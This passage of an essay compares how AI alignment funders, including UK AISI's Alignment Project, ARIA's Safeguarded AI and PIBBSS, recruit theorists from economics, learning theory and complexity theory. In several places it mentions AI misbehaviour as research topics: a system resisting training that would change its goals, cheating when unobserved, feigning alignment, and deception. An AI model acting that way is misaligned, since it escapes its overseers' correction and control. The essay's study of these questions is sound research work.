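For 2023 PIBBSS chose 18 fellows, who had about three more years of research experience on average, and required three progress reports from each. The organisers were considerably happier with the research. One fellow quoted in PIBBSS's *Retrospective* learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be useless for studying artificial networks. Another, Guillaume Corlouer, compared singular learning theory's predictions with gradient descent on very small models. The two agreed when training escaped from an ordinary region into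 a singular one, but seemed to conflict when it got stuck in a singular region. Recording such mixed results is a benefit of the programme.

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who took part, and there was no comparison group. In 2022, 8 of the 10 mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would have done otherwise, but they could have thought so even if no theory had helped alignment research. A scan mainly produces people who know two fields, so a funder would have to follow their work for several years to judge the scan.

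### Stating a problem so that an outsider can solve it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, starts from gaps in existing alignment proposals. For each proposal, its researchers sketch a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe, and look for steps that nobody can yet support. AISI expected many of these gaps to become well-defined problems in existing fields, and planned to fund experts who weren't yet working on alignment. It thought the problems already available could occupy ten times as many theorists. The blog post *Alignment problems for economists* had earlier proposed a similar collection of problems for economists who don't know machine learning.

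AISI hopes to prove that certain training games reward honesty, but such a proof matters only if training finds the winning strategy. AISI noted that learning theory guarantees this only when everything is convex. Real networks don't meet that condition, so AISI hoped that singular learning theory would describe them more closely.

For an economist, the most accessible request in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is about contracts. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll dropped the usual assumption that the principal knows all the agent's options, and proved that the contract that guarantees the principal the highest profit pays the agent a fixed share of output.

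Suppose a workshop owner knows one way for a worker to produce goods worth £100, with effort that the worker values at £16. A 40% share leaves the worker £24 better off. The worker will switch to another method only if it leaves them at least as well off, so it must produce goods worth at least £60, of which the owner keeps at least £36. No other share guarantees the owner as much. A bonus can leave the owner with much less. If the owner pays £40 whenever output reaches £50, a worker who finds an effortless way to produce exactly £50 will use it, and the owner will keep only £10.

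The theorem assumes that no action can seriously harm the principal. Suppose the worker finds an effortless shortcut that produces £100 of goods 70% of the time and causes £1,000 of damage the other 30%. If the worker doesn't pay for damage, the shortcut is worth £28 to them, more than £24, while the owner loses £258 on average. The owner could forbid every method except the known one, but would then lose any better method the worker might find. AISI asked economists for the best mechanism when the principal can lower the chance of harm only by accepting a less useful AI system.

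AISI also warned economists that an AI system may act to avoid being changed if it knows training can change its goals. Economists' usual models leave out this possibility.

In *Learning Theory*, UK AISI asks for a way to predict or bound how much a model's behaviour would vary with the order of its training data, using the model's size and statistics of the data blocks. Ten blocks can go in about 3.6 million different orders, but an experimenter could train a small model on 30 random ones and measure the variation, which would make a good baseline. A theory would be worth having if it matched those measurements and also predicted the variation for a model too expensive to train 30 times.

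AISI also asked learning theorists to examine the assumptions of existing models of training. Two of its questions involve theories from the six borrowings: whether influence functions can find the smallest set of data to remove to suppress a harmful ability, and whether the local learning coefficient can predict changes in a model's honesty. AISI complained that most explanations of failures such as the reversal curse are stories told after the fact, whereas a useful theory would have predicted the failures.

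Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, received the most self-contained questions. Many concern *debate*, in which AI systems argue and a human judges, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy. In one version, a "prover" makes claims and an "estimator" judges how likely they are to be true. The proof that a good enough estimator exists uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* invites readers to prove that the exponential running time is unavoidable or find a counterexample. A mathematician could settle this without training a network, although the answer wouldn't show whether human judges behave as the proof assumes.

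### What the Alignment Project paid for

UK AISI turned these questions into a grant programme, the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. It chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated, and sorted the questions by discipline so applicants could find the ones in their own field. By February 2026 new backers had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

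UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 of all applications. The successful projects were in 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. A call sorted by discipline can attract many applicants, but the figures don't include how many of them were new to alignment.

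AISI offered help as well as money. The timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor. Grantees could also get cloud computing, AI model credits, and advice from an AISI alignment researcher throughout the project. This provides some of what a joint appointment would, without requiring the grantee to join a laboratory.

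Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one of the economics projects. They study how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time, and how developers could use *memory design* to influence its behaviour. Developers can build a system that forgets, which employers can't do with a worker. For example, a system that can't remember which of its answers people checked may find it harder to learn when it can cheat without being caught.

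*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), a paper on the same subject, is an example of what such work can produce. It treats a developer's safety policy as what economists call a mechanism, in this case a public commitment about which test results permit which uses of a model. It also distinguishes the average bias a designer expects an AI system to have from the designer's uncertainty about that bias. If a system always recommends 5 mg too much of a drug, a doctor who knows this can subtract 5 mg, but no fixed correction will help if the system is right on average and may be 3 mg off in either direction. The paper's aims include justifying existing safety practices and providing a common language for alignment failures. The distinction would count as a payoff if a developer used it to get right a decision they would otherwise have got wrong.

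At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a different training method. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a network will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed the new method, Energy Conserving Descent, so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether developers could use it to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

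People who apply singular learning theory to ordinary networks rely on the doubtful assumption that gradient descent behaves roughly like Bayesian sampling. Silverstein and Ganguli instead change the training method so that its distribution is known. But developers would have to give up the optimisers they already use, so the new method should be compared with Adam using the same amount of compute.

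In February 2026, UK AISI expected to open another round that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason. Interruptions probably harm this approach more than others, because economists and mathematicians who have just become interested in alignment can easily return to their own fields.

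### Backing one mathematical programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another UK government funder and one of the Alignment Project's backers, concentrated its funding more narrowly. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 and aimed to use AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. One part of the programme would build tools for writing models and proofs. For another part, ARIA (2025) offered one organisation an £18 million grant to develop AI systems that could use the tools.

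ARIA cancelled that grant before choosing a recipient. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he had expected, so ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already concluded that ARIA would most likely reject every applicant. When a colleague suggested stopping the selection immediately, he agreed.

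Ammann had by then moved to ARIA, and later became the programme's director. In May 2026 she wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million had gone to the mathematical tools. She added that the plan had also changed because countries had become less likely to agree that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematical safeguards. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

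The tools are based on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine. An engineer might describe a power station with differential equations, its control software with a diagram of states, and its electronics with a circuit diagram. Ammann is betting that category theory can provide one language for all of these, so that people and AI agents can combine the descriptions and prove things about the whole system.

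She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the basis of modern databases. Codd's model is a good example of an abstract theory that proved useful, but because it is one of the theories that survived, it is weak evidence of a new theory's chances.

The lesson for funders from ARIA's change of plan is that, as AI systems get better at finding proofs, the scarce things are a precise statement of what to prove and a checker that people can trust. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort auditing specifications and assumptions, because a correct proof gives no protection if it rests on a false assumption.

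She expects the programme's most measurable results to be verified systems that users can compare with existing ones, and its most important applications to come after it ends in 2027. Any new foundation may find its most important applications late, but this makes the programme hard to judge, because a lack of major applications by 2027 wouldn't count against it.

ARIA also funds rival ideas on a smaller scale. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 projects outside the main programme, with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Daniel Murfet's project is on singular learning theory, and Vanessa Kosoy's applies learning theory to alignment. Joar Skalse, the critic of singular learning theory, is investigating whether language models can write large expert systems based on logic. The 15 projects together cost at most £7.5 million, less than half of the cancelled grant.

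### Starting from the problem

Other funders named the problems and left applicants to choose the theory. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend $40 million through a 2025 call for proposals in 21 research areas, such as jailbreaks and models that only pretend to be aligned. Only two areas fell under its heading for principled, theory-like approaches: estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour from a model's internal activity, and explaining why networks learn one solution when others fit the training data equally well. It also observed that interpretability methods had seldom outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals, and it wanted to fund work that applied interpretability to realistic tasks.

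Schmidt Sciences, also a backer of the Alignment Project, organised its main 2026 call by types of failure. Its paper *The Science of Trustworthy AI* compares misalignment to problems in control theory, economics and contract law. The funder expects progress to require ideas from other fields, and also wants to know which theoretical predictions about what networks learn hold in practice.

Schmidt Sciences preferred teams from several laboratories and offered them computing and software engineering support. The common reasons it lists for rejecting proposals include vague methods instead of concrete experiments and baselines, and no explanation of what people would learn if the project failed. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) summarises a smaller call, which offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting and reducing deception by AI models.

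| Programme | How it organised the search | Size of each award |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS fellowship, 2022 | People from many fields | $3,000 a month for three months |
| Alignment Project, first round | Problems sorted by discipline | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Safeguarded AI, cancelled grant | One mathematical programme | £18 million |
| Mathematics for Safe AI | Several mathematical approaches | Up to £500,000 |
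| Schmidt Sciences, main 2026 call | Types of failure | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more |

### Should funders sort by source field?

The best reason to sort by field is that specialists can recognise a problem they know how to solve. A contract theorist might ignore a call about "scheming" but see immediately what is missing from Carroll's theorem. This recognition should matter most for theories that need a lot of adaptation.

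But a funder who starts with a field may end up choosing problems that suit the field's tools. AISI warns that when researchers can't tell which problems matter most, they choose those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. To avoid this, it derives each problem from a safety case, but this works only if the safety case includes everything important.

A commenter on AISI's post thought that some ideas, such as systematic human error, might be too broad to define first and apply afterwards. The person who replied proposed a narrower version. A debate could allow for judges being wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions, instead of assuming that they make only random mistakes, and report uncertainty if those errors could change the result. One error can reverse a conclusion that depends on a single answer, but two errors can't reverse one that depends on a 120–80 majority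 among 200 answers. The person who replied acknowledged that this is still a big assumption about people, but it is weaker than the original one.

Sorting calls by field also makes it easier to forget to compare a theory with simpler baselines. An economist who answers an economics call competes mainly with other economists. In a call about predicting misbehaviour, a proposal based on the learning coefficient would compete with simpler measurements. That comparison is useful because a simpler measurement did far better than the learning coefficient in Pythia-1B. AISI assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's abilities, but didn't mention baselines in its announcement.

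Staff expertise also limits a funder's choice of theories. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains that some fields have more detailed questions mostly because AISI's researchers and their collaborators had worked on them. One of those researchers, Marshall, has a doctorate in quantum computing and now applies complexity theory to alignment, mostly to debate. A funder without such a person might struggle to write a good problem or recognise a good solution.

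Funders could reasonably compromise by advertising to each field separately but grouping proposals by problem for review. Economists would still find questions in familiar terms, but reviewers would compare their proposals with all others on the same problem, including those that borrow no theory.

### Records that would show whether it worked

Funders are in a good position to find out how often borrowing pays off, since they have a list of every attempt they paid for, including the failures. Before each project starts, a funder could record:

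- whether the researchers had worked on alignment before
- which theory they plan to borrow, and which of its assumptions is most likely to fail
- what payoff they expect, and which simpler method they will compare it with

Two or three years later, the funder could check whether the assumption held, whether the theory worked better than the simpler method, and whether anyone outside the team had used the result.

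The 41 applicants whom AISI shortlisted but didn't fund could serve as a comparison group. If many of them did the same work with other money, the grants made less difference than they seem to have. The comparison would be rough, because AISI presumably funded the proposals it thought were best. The groups are also small. If 30% of the funded projects and 15% of those in the comparison group succeeded, the difference would be less than two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it. Several funders would have to keep the same records and combine them to detect even a doubling of the success rate.

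Funders could help researchers learn from individual failures much sooner by making part of the final payment depend on a short public report from any team whose theory didn't work. The team would explain which assumption failed and how they found out. Anyone considering the same theory could then read the report before spending months on the same problem.
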